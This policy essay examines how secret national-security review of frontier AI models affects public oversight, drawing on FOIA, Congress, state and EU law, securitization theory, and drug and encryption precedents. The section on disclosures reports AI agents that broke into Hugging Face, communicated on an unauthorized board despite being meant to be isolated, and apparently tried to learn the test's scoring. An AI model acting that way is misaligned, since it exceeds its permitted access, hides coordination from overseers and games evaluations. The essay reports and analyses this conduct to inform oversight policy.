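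The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal records, with nine exemptions. The first covers properly classified records. In 1974, Congress let judges read such records privately and decide whether the classification was proper. In practice, judges usually accept an agency's sworn explanation if it seems plausible. The act has never applied to AI companies' own files, so even before 2026 it covered only what they had given the government, except for trade secrets.

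Protect Democracy's request for the review framework is the best evidence of how public oversight works for AI. The group filed it on 7 August, sued at the start of September and within two weeks narrowed it to four kinds of record. One was the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. Bot Mutiny notes that nothing on the government's list of withheld records fits that description, so outsiders still don't know whether written terms exist.

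The government withheld some pages on grounds other than security. Its grounds for withholding the draft executive order would have applied equally to an order on any other subject. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on whether any of the government's grounds was valid, and a judge may yet order some disclosure. The lawsuit also forced officials to reveal the framework's title, date and length.

### People who talk

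An employee of an AI company can warn the public with less legal risk than an NSA employee can. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that could have stripped former staff of their shares for criticizing the company, and California law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to CBS News. That September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

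A federal employee who publishes classified test results may be committing a crime, even if the results reveal a serious failure. She can lawfully take them to an inspector general or, by set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. These are real safeguards, but they depend on a few people deciding to act on information that nobody else has. If more safety researchers do classified work, fewer of them will be able to do what Coxon did.

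Journalists have more protection than their sources. American courts rarely let the government stop a newspaper from publishing a secret. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios and other outlets, but reporters can't check those accounts against a document they haven't seen. Some journalists want the document itself, and the editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication, wrote a sworn statement supporting Protect Democracy's request for a court order (Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*).

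Outside evaluators have always needed a company's permission, which it can withdraw. If AI is labeled a security issue, they may also need the government's permission, because an evaluator who works on a classified test can't publish the result. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that it is unclear what government testing is for if the largest developers hire their own evaluators, as the administration encourages them to do.

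### No duty to report

Trump's Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, does not require officials to tell Congress, GAO or the public how many models they have reviewed, what they found or how often the NSA's director decided that a model was covered. Officials must follow appropriate confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements when a developer gives the government access to a model, so some of the secrecy protects companies' property. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Most modern executive orders contain this provision, but here it means that a developer could not use the order to sue officials who ignored its procedure or favoured a competitor.

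Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that keeping a test classified can stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role and offers no way to get information through freedom-of-information requests. The missing summary is a real gap. But she overstates the effect of the other two omissions, because GAO's powers and the Freedom of Information Act come from Congress and apply whether or not an order mentions them. Congress could also pass a law requiring a yearly report on the reviews.

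### What lawmakers complained about

On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials about the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting AI models. They were referring to the June order that made Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and to a request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which Fortune (2026) also describes. According to CyberScoop, they also thought the administration had been too passive, notably over the Hugging Face break-in in July.

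The senators' main worry was that customers would turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones (quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026), they asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", and for the public standards officials use to judge a model. They did not ask the government to stop treating AI as a security matter. Their position suggests that a government can publish its rules while keeping its tests secret.

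Democrats had obvious reasons to criticize Trump three months before an election, but some Republicans were uneasy too. Two days later, Sen. Jim Banks of Indiana sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questions about the oversight of unreleased models (Office of Sen. Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). In September, Todd Young, also from Indiana, pressed the White House for more oversight and warned of attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026).

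Two disputes are better evidence of weakened oversight than the general complaints, because in both lawmakers asked for specific information. One concerns the Pentagon, which in May announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given no details except that the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" on those networks, despite earlier requests from Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*, neither the Pentagon nor the companies had published the agreements. Congress therefore could not easily judge whether the agreements limited surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two issues that had led to Anthropic losing its Pentagon work.

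The other dispute is about how Executive Order 14409 changed before Trump signed it. In October Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal, citing press reports, said that a draft from May had required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. They said that officials made the process voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to Trump.

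李 reports in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* that Warren and Blumenthal asked for the drafts, meeting records and the companies' answers to a 31-question survey, all by 19 October. The senators' account rests on press reports and could be wrong in places. If it is broadly right, a few companies had the information, standing and power to change the policy, while two senators were still asking to read the drafts four months after Trump had signed it. National security doesn't explain that difference very well, because the government wanted to examine those same companies' models.

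Congress also chose not to use powers it had. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into regulation, the United States would lose the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". Securitizing actors usually make such claims to get emergency action, but Johnson made his to argue against it.

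Advocates may have helped make AI look dangerous enough for security agencies to take an interest, but some of the groups that had warned about extinction wanted more public control than a secret, voluntary review would provide. In September, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports sent Senate leaders a letter, posted by ARI (2026). The coalition complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do, and asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

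### How much still came out

The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that treating AI as a security matter has not silenced public debate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, as did METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization.

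METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. Within weeks, OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine this detailed information about a dangerous capability, whereas three years earlier it had not announced that someone had hacked its messaging system.

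OpenAI had less choice this time, however, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. The case shows only that a company will explain an incident once the victim has made it public, not that companies now volunteer such information. But Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed their own incidents. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, so the public has probably heard about only a small fraction.

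The reports also cover the companies' conduct much better than the government's. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* points out that when an AI system causes trouble in the real world, outsiders can't tell whether a government review was incomplete, out of date or skipped. The new framework wasn't finished in July, so it could not have prevented the break-in, but CAISI already had an agreement to test OpenAI's models. METR could examine what OpenAI's agents did but couldn't tell whether federal testers had missed a warning sign.

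Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. On 28 September Warren and Blumenthal asked the Treasury why the government had announced no federal investigation of the companies. Two days later an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

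The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, which the NSA cannot do under Executive Order 14409. But the FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the FTC's inquiry is not fully separate from the president's AI policy.

The administration does not seem to have taken AI out of ordinary politics. Senators from both parties question officials, a non-profit is suing them, and a judge has ruled against the Pentagon. In the Copenhagen School's terms, officials have securitized parts of AI policy, mainly the testing of cyber capabilities, while the rest is still openly contested.

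### Laws in the states and in Europe

Several governments have also given themselves new powers over AI companies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The federal government might still interfere with such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The stated aim was to spare companies from following many different rules, so this threat to oversight came from deregulation and had little to do with secrecy.

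New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has a law on AI audits, which matters because a developer's report gives only the developer's account of what it did.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern who checks AI systems. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and limited their freedom to take jobs with the companies they audit. Auditors who hope to work for a developer have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 addresses this conflict of interest, which SB 813 could make worse.

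The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A voluntary American review does not affect these powers, and any developer that wants European customers is subject to them. It is too early to say how firmly the Commission will use them.

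Many of these rules give officials more information than they give the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymized yearly summary. The European Commission must protect trade secrets, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. None of these governments can make the NSA release its findings, so a regulator in New York or Brussels could learn about a company's own tests and still not know what American intelligence officials think of the same model.

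### Watching the companies and watching the state

Supporters of classified review can argue that it adds oversight, because officials now see models that nobody outside the companies saw before. This is partly true, but British and American testers were already examining some unreleased models before Trump signed the order. The order mainly added the NSA's expertise in hacking.

But the order gave officials no power to stop a release. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, and that nobody had explained what would happen when testers found a threat (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). Officials have still found other ways to apply pressure, as with GPT-5.6. So the government probably oversees AI companies more closely than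 it did in 2025, with better information and greater informal influence.

Classified review can weaken the public's oversight of the government while strengthening the government's hold on companies. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into water systems, and the developer releases it anyway. The public would not know whether the NSA had objected or whether the developer had ignored it. After an attack, the developer could point out that the government had reviewed the model, and the government could reply that the review was voluntary, but neither would have to disclose the findings.

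Closed oversight is better than none. A secret court supervised the NSA's collection of telephone records and restricted it in 2009 after finding repeated violations. But that court usually heard only the government's side, and it kept renewing the programme, which a federal appeals court found unlawful once opponents could argue against it in public.

Governments can oversee companies without shutting the public out. The Associated Press gives the example of the US agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Results from testing an AI model's hacking ability need more secrecy than crash-test results, but the number of models reviewed needs very little.

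The table compares each check before 2026 with its position in December 2026, and rates the evidence that security treatment changed it.

| Check | Access before 2026 | Access in December 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Could question officials and companies, but passed no frontier AI law | Same powers; Pentagon contracts and the order's drafts in dispute | Moderate, because party control explains much of it |
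| GAO and inspectors general | Broad access to civilian agencies | Same powers, but more of the work is at the NSA and the White House | Weak; it rests on the rules, without a known case |
| Courts | Few federal AI decisions to review | One ruling against the Pentagon, one deferring to it | Moderate, from two conflicting cases |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Federal records, minus trade secrets and internal advice | All 60 pages on the review framework withheld | Strong for this request, but no known ruling on the exemptions |
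| Whistleblowers | Company staff could speak, sometimes at a financial cost | Company staff speak more freely; people doing classified work cannot | Weak; the law is clear but its effect on AI is not |
| Press | Company announcements, CAISI's reports and leaks | Detailed reports on incidents; mostly leaks about the government's review | Moderate |
| Outside evaluators | With a company's permission | Still with permission; CAISI's new findings are unavailable for comparison | Strong that CAISI stopped publishing, weak that evaluators lost access to models |
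| State and EU regulators | Few powers over frontier developers | More reporting duties, and enforcement powers in the EU | Strong that their powers grew, for reasons other than security treatment |

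## When emergency treatment is justified, and what could replace it

Losing some public oversight might be worth it if this prevented a catastrophe. Securitization theory offers no way to tell when it would be, because the Copenhagen School studies how people construct threats and leaves aside whether the threats are real. Wæver's general preference for desecuritization doesn't settle the question either. If testers found that a new AI model could shut down power grids, an official could learn a lot from the theory about how governments abuse emergencies, but not whether the discovery was a real emergency.

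Rita Floyd, who works on the ethics of security, thinks scholars should first judge whether a threat exists. Lewis-Jones quotes her in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* as saying that securitization without a real threat is "most definitely the wrong political and ethical choice".

### Floyd's criteria

Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) sets out just securitization theory, which she modelled on just war theory, a centuries-old attempt to limit when states may fight and how. She also defines "securitization" more narrowly than the Copenhagen School does, requiring not just an audience's agreement but also the use of measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, usually because of the harm they risk.

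Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, a summary of the book, gives eleven criteria. The first five concern whether anyone may start:

1. **Just reason.** An objective existential threat exists. This means a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species.
2. **Just referent.** The referent object deserves protection. People always do. A state does only if it meets its own people's basic needs to a minimum level and respects the needs of outsiders.
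3. **Right intention.** The securitizing actor sincerely means to protect the referent object it has named.
4. **Proportionality.** The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only the good of dealing with the threat counts.
5. **Chance of success.** Securitization has a reasonable chance of working, and a better one than less harmful alternatives.

Three more concern how officials carry it out:

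6. **Proportionate measures.** The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat.
7. **Necessity.** The measures are likely to work, cause as little harm as possible, and do less harm to the referent object than dropping them would.
8. **Discrimination.** Officials respect a limited set of relevant human rights.

The last three concern how it ends:

9. **Timing.** It ends when officials have neutralized the threat and any related new ones, or immediately if it was unjustified from the start.
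10. **Action.** Officials ideally announce the end in public, and stop both the security language and the measures at once.
11. **Long-term aim.** They repair whatever might otherwise bring the emergency back.

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of *The Duty to Secure* (Floyd, 2024), Floyd calls a threat "objective" if the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe in it, even if officials later turn out to be wrong. Her criteria are still very demanding. The criminologist Ian Loader, responding to her in the same symposium, quotes her admission that no real securitization may ever have met them all.

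### A secret review and a temporary halt

Here are two measures that a government might take against a dangerous model. In the first, every frontier developer must submit its models to a secret review before release, and officials may hold a model back without publishing the threshold or their findings. This is harsher than the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, which may be too mild to count as securitization under Floyd's definition. In the second, officials order a developer to withdraw a model from sale for 30 days after testers find that it lets people with little skill attack power grids.

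| Criterion | Secret review | Temporary halt |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Weak for most models, since nobody has yet found a danger | Strong if the finding is sound and the attacks could threaten survival |
| Just referent | Met if the aim is to protect people | Met for the same reason |
| Right intention | Doubtful if the testers also want the model for hacking | Doubtful if officials have a quarrel with the developer |
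| Proportionality | Depends on how much danger secrecy prevents | Depends on the risk of attack and on who relies on the model |
| Chance of success | Must do better than a review with public rules | Must do better than repairing the safeguards while the model stays on sale |
| Proportionate measures | Secrecy covers only test questions and unfixed flaws | The order covers only the dangerous uses, if the developer can separate them |
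| Necessity | Fails if a less secret review would work as well | Fails if attackers can easily switch to a similar model |
| Discrimination | Developers keep a fair hearing, and researchers keep their freedom to publish | Developers keep a fair hearing, and officials don't single out foreigners without good reason |
| Timing | Has no obvious end, because new models keep arriving | Ends when the developer has fixed the flaw |
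| Action | Officials announce the end and drop the secrecy | Officials publicly lift the order |
| Long-term aim | Old findings become public, so outsiders can check them | A regular recall procedure replaces the emergency order |

The halt does better because it responds to a specific finding and has a natural end. But officials can only make that finding if someone has tested the model, so arguing for halts also means arguing for some kind of testing. The testing doesn't have to be secret at every stage.

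Disagreement about AI risk affects the first criterion most. Floyd's summary sets no minimum probability for the danger. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that frontier models will escape human control may think that easily sufficient, while someone who finds the idea fanciful will see no just reason. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that the theory depends on identifying real threats but doesn't adequately address how complicated this is. The case of AI supports the objection, because well-informed people look at the same systems and reach very different estimates of the risk.

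They might also agree on the danger but disagree about whether it is existential. Floyd counts a foreign campaign to manipulate elections as an existential threat even if it kills no one, because it could destroy a country's character as a democracy. By that standard, a long national power cut is probably an existential threat, but a series of online bank robberies probably isn't. A government could still stop an AI model that helps bank robbers, but only through ordinary law.

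Proportionality also depends heavily on probability. Floyd offers no formula, but an example with invented figures shows the effect. If a halt would cost users and the developer $500 million, and the attack it is meant to prevent would do $100 billion of damage, the halt breaks even if it lowers the chance of an attack by half a percentage point, since $500 million is 0.5% of $100 billion. An official who thinks it would lower the chance by five points should order it, while a colleague who agrees about everything else but expects a reduction of only a tenth of a point should not.

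Whether the halt is justified also depends on what other models can do. If attackers can download an equally capable model, withdrawing this one protects almost nobody and takes a useful tool from the people repairing flaws. If this model is months ahead of the rest, even a short halt gives hospitals and power companies time to prepare.

Whether the review should be secret depends less on the facts about AI. People who expect sudden jumps in capability have good reason to want every model tested before release, but even they don't need the time limit or the appeal procedure to be secret. The broad version of secrecy therefore seems to fail the necessity test on most views of the danger.

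Secrecy also works against one of Floyd's aims, which is to help the public hold officials to account for how they practise security. She wants people to judge officials by the evidence available at the time, which the public can't do if that evidence is classified.

Floyd's theory has a gap that matters for AI. It doesn't require the securitizing actor to have legitimate authority, because Floyd follows the Copenhagen School in holding that companies and campaign groups can securitize too. It also doesn't require an audience's consent, which Loader finds surprising. An official with no clear legal power to stop a model might therefore satisfy the theory, as long as the danger was real and the measures were careful, though most people would also want a law authorizing the official to act.

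### When a government must act

Some advocates go further and say that governments have a duty to stop dangerous AI. In the 2024 chapter, Floyd says that a government may securitize an issue if the evidence suggests that this is the best option, but has a duty to do so only if it has also tried less harmful measures and they have failed. Trying those measures gives officials better evidence and sometimes partly solves the problem.

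She makes an exception when officials already know that the alternatives won't work. A government facing incoming missiles, for example, doesn't have to try diplomacy before shooting them down.

Floyd argues that officials should give ordinary measures enough time to fail before turning to emergency ones, but not so much that people come to harm unnecessarily. For an outbreak of dengue fever, the wait might be days or weeks, because doctors can count new infections. For climate change, it could be 18 months or more. She argues that a deadlier threat doesn't always justify a shorter wait, because by this stage officials have already established that the danger is serious enough for emergency measures.

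For a flaw in one AI model, the wait could be short, because testers can check within days whether a repair has worked. The risk of losing control of AI is much harder to measure, because there is no equivalent of an infection count. A year without a disaster might mean that the precautions are working or that nobody has yet built a system capable of causing one.

Floyd uses "ordinary measures" to mean concrete steps that a government has put in place, including new laws that fit normal procedure. The United States has tried voluntary testing for frontier models, but not binding federal law. So it is hard to argue on her terms that ordinary politics has been tried and failed there. Advocates who claim a duty to halt AI development would have to rely on the missile exception, and they would need strong evidence that no law could work in time.

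### Treating AI like a medicine

A government can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argued that some writers had confused the politics of threat with the politics of risk. These writers thought that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against merely possible dangers.

Karlson (2025), in *Conceptual framework to study the politics of climate risk management*, lists three features of Corry's account. Risks are more diffuse than existential threats. Governments respond by changing the conditions that make harm possible, which often means changing the thing they want to protect. Governments also prefer long-term programmes to a single decisive act.

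Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital. A government that sees this as a threat will look for the criminals or try to take the model away from them. One that sees it as a risk will also ask why the hospital was so easy to break into, and might require it to repair its software and practise working without computers, so that the next attack does less harm. Resilience here means this kind of preparation, which helps against models that no government can recall.

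Drug regulation shows how precaution can work. A US company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has 30 days to object, and the trial can begin if it doesn't. If it stops the trial, it must explain why in writing. The first volunteers usually get at most a tenth of the dose that animal tests suggest would be safe. The company then tests the drug on larger groups, and cannot sell it until the FDA approves it for a particular use. Doctors and patients keep reporting side effects while the drug is on sale.

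The FDA keeps some information confidential, such as manufacturing methods, but publishes its rules and its reasons for approving new drugs. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend it immediately but must then offer the company a prompt hearing. The only known use of this emergency power was in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. A similar power over AI models would let a government order the 30-day halt without improvising a legal basis or suspending normal procedure.

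The comparison has limits. Most drugs have a few approved uses, while people use a single AI model for thousands of things. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas a model can harm people who have never heard of it. And companies spend years testing a drug, but often replace an AI model within months.

### Rules that come too late or never end

The speed of AI development is the best reason to doubt that ordinary regulation will be enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI is speeding up its own development. If this continues, a rule that takes three years to write could govern systems that nobody uses any more. OpenAI has an interest in making its technology sound powerful, but it was also asking for regulation, and "early signs" is a fairly modest claim.

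The history of drug regulation strengthens this worry. Congress required companies to show that drugs were safe in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people. It required proof that drugs worked in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Both laws came after disasters that society could survive and learn from. A system that improves this way isn't good enough for advocates who expect the first serious loss of control over AI to be unrecoverable.

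Legislators can solve part of this problem by creating emergency powers in advance and letting a regulator update technical thresholds without a new law. But they have to do this before the danger arrives, and someone still has to notice the danger in time. The case for emergency treatment is therefore much stronger if AI systems become dangerous over a few weeks than over several years.

Permanent risk management has its own dangers. Karlson reviews research on how governments handle climate risk and finds that treating a problem as a risk often takes it out of political debate. Experts produce estimates that look objective and that people without technical training find hard to challenge. The problem comes to seem normal, and officials may watch more closely the people or places they consider risky. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, 2024) reports a similar loss of political debate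 in four European cases, where risk management also hindered more fundamental change.

This research is about flooding and other effects of climate change, so it is only suggestive for AI, but the worry easily applies there too. Identity checks on users of powerful models and monitoring of large computing facilities would both be precautions. They could expand gradually without anyone declaring an emergency, so nobody could end them by declaring the emergency over. This supports the hope of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells that AI will end up in conventional policymaking, and it means a regulator needs political supervision as much as an intelligence agency does.

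### How encryption left the weapons list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the United States listed most encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The NSA, which advised on the licences, wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI feared losing the ability to wiretap criminals.

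An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 the government agreed to let companies export software with 40-bit keys fairly easily. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in about eight days. Netscape was then selling its browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad.

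Software companies pressed for change because they were losing foreign customers. They had allies among cryptographers, civil liberties groups and members of Congress from both parties. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996.

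Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. In a separate case, the engineer Philip Karn challenged a decision that let him export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. A judge in Washington dismissed his claim and deferred to the government on national security.

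Congress had also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the question. Thirteen of its committee's sixteen members got security clearances and classified briefings. In 1996 they recommended loosening the controls. They also concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without the secret information, which officials had often said was impossible.

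The government loosened the rules in three main steps:

- **November 1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could export 56-bit software for two years if they promised to develop products that would let the authorities recover the keys.
- **September 1998:** The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit software, and allowed stronger encryption for customers such as banks and insurers. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.
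- **January 2000:** Companies could export ordinary consumer software with keys of any length after a single technical review.

By then a bill to loosen the controls had more than 250 sponsors in the House of Representatives. A federal appeals court had upheld Bernstein's victory in May 1999, but it withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case, and the government issued the new rules before the rehearing. Since no final ruling forced the government to act, commercial and political pressure probably mattered more than the courts. The controls were also failing, because foreign companies had begun to sell strong encryption.

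Officials kept some control. They still reviewed many products before export, with the NSA involved, and required companies to report some sales. Exports to embargoed countries remained illegal, and some foreign governments could buy strong encryption only under licence. Some of the damage also lasted. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

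By Floyd's criteria, the change is an odd kind of desecuritization because officials had not neutralized the threat from foreign spies and criminals. But the measures no longer had a chance of success, and they were harming people the government was supposed to protect, such as Americans who shopped online.

### What carries over to AI

The legal arguments over AI could resemble those in Bernstein's case. A researcher who wants to publish a way around a model's safeguards can cite it, although the appeals ruling was withdrawn and is therefore weak authority. Publishing model weights is less clearly speech, because nobody reads billions of numbers for the ideas in them.

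The National Research Council's method would also work well for AI. A committee whose members mostly have security clearances could examine the NSA's AI tests and tell the public whether the secret evidence supports the policy, without publishing the tests.

De Mooy takes another lesson from export controls. For decades officials published the key lengths and computer speeds that triggered a licence requirement, so companies could work out their own obligations even though the officials' methods of assessment stayed secret. Similar published thresholds would help AI developers, but no single number describes a model's danger as well as key length describes the effort of guessing a key.

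The politics also differ. In the 1990s, software companies and civil liberties groups both wanted looser rules on encryption. Many AI companies now want light rules too, but the campaigners who complain about secrecy often want stricter ones. Stronger encryption also mostly protected its users, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Anyone with a good textbook could write an encryption program, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, so controls on AI may work for longer, at least until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

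### Public rules around secret tests

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release. She proposes to judge any such review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how to challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. Her answers include most of the protections that people expect from an ordinary regulator, and several have precedents in secret work:

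| Safeguard | De Mooy's proposal | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | Name the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence | Key lengths in encryption rules |
| Time limit | Set a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model | The FDA's 30 days to object to a drug trial |
| Written reasons | Choose one of five outcomes and explain it | The FDA's written explanation when it stops a trial |
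| Appeal | Let another government authority hear the case | The hearing after an emergency suspension of a drug |
| Reports to Congress | Give an unclassified summary, with yearly public figures on reviews, their length and outcomes | Yearly counts of requests to the secret surveillance court |
| Expiry date | Return the question to Congress if officials repeatedly fail to report | The 2015 deadline on the law behind the NSA's collection of call records |

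The threshold is the hardest to get right. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ computing operations used to train a model, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, sets it at 10²⁶. A developer can work out this number before training begins. But De Mooy points out that better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs, and that further training can make a model more dangerous without taking it past the limit. She would use such a number only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

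People who fear AI most will probably object to De Mooy's time limit, because once it expires the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and say why. The FDA uses the same default for starting a trial, but requires approval before a sale. Which default is better depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Automatic release makes sense for a model that is only slightly better than those already available. It makes less sense for one that has just shown it can copy itself out of a test environment, though De Mooy's approach would let officials restrict that model under a separate law if Congress had passed one.

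Her expiry rule is also fairly weak, because it applies only if officials keep failing to report. An agency could report on time and still run a bad process for decades. A fixed expiry date would force Congress to vote on the review either way, though Congress can renew a law without examining it closely.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. In it, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud computing services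 for the government.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the trusted partners that get early access, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would answer De Mooy's question about access while giving up little secrecy. The independent assessors are a more limited improvement. Lincoln Laboratory and similar centres rely on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they are better placed to resist an AI company than to contradict the Pentagon. They could catch a badly designed test, but the public would still have to trust their findings.

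Developers also need to know what to do before a government review begins. METR (2025) published an example of a company safety and security framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on California's law. It covers how to identify risks, sort them into tiers and reduce them. METR does not believe that the example reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

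Somebody therefore has to check what companies write. Brundage (2026), with co-authors from more than two dozen organizations, finds that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The proposed Great American AI Act would require independent audits, security testing and more transparency. It came out around the same time as OpenAI's own blueprint in June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Officials could publish thresholds and reasons under the present executive order, but only Congress can grant and limit a new power to compel developers to submit models.

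Even a well-designed review, whether public or secret, could easily miss important capabilities if it tests one model on its own. De Mooy warns that these capabilities increasingly come from several models working together, as in the Hugging Face break-in.
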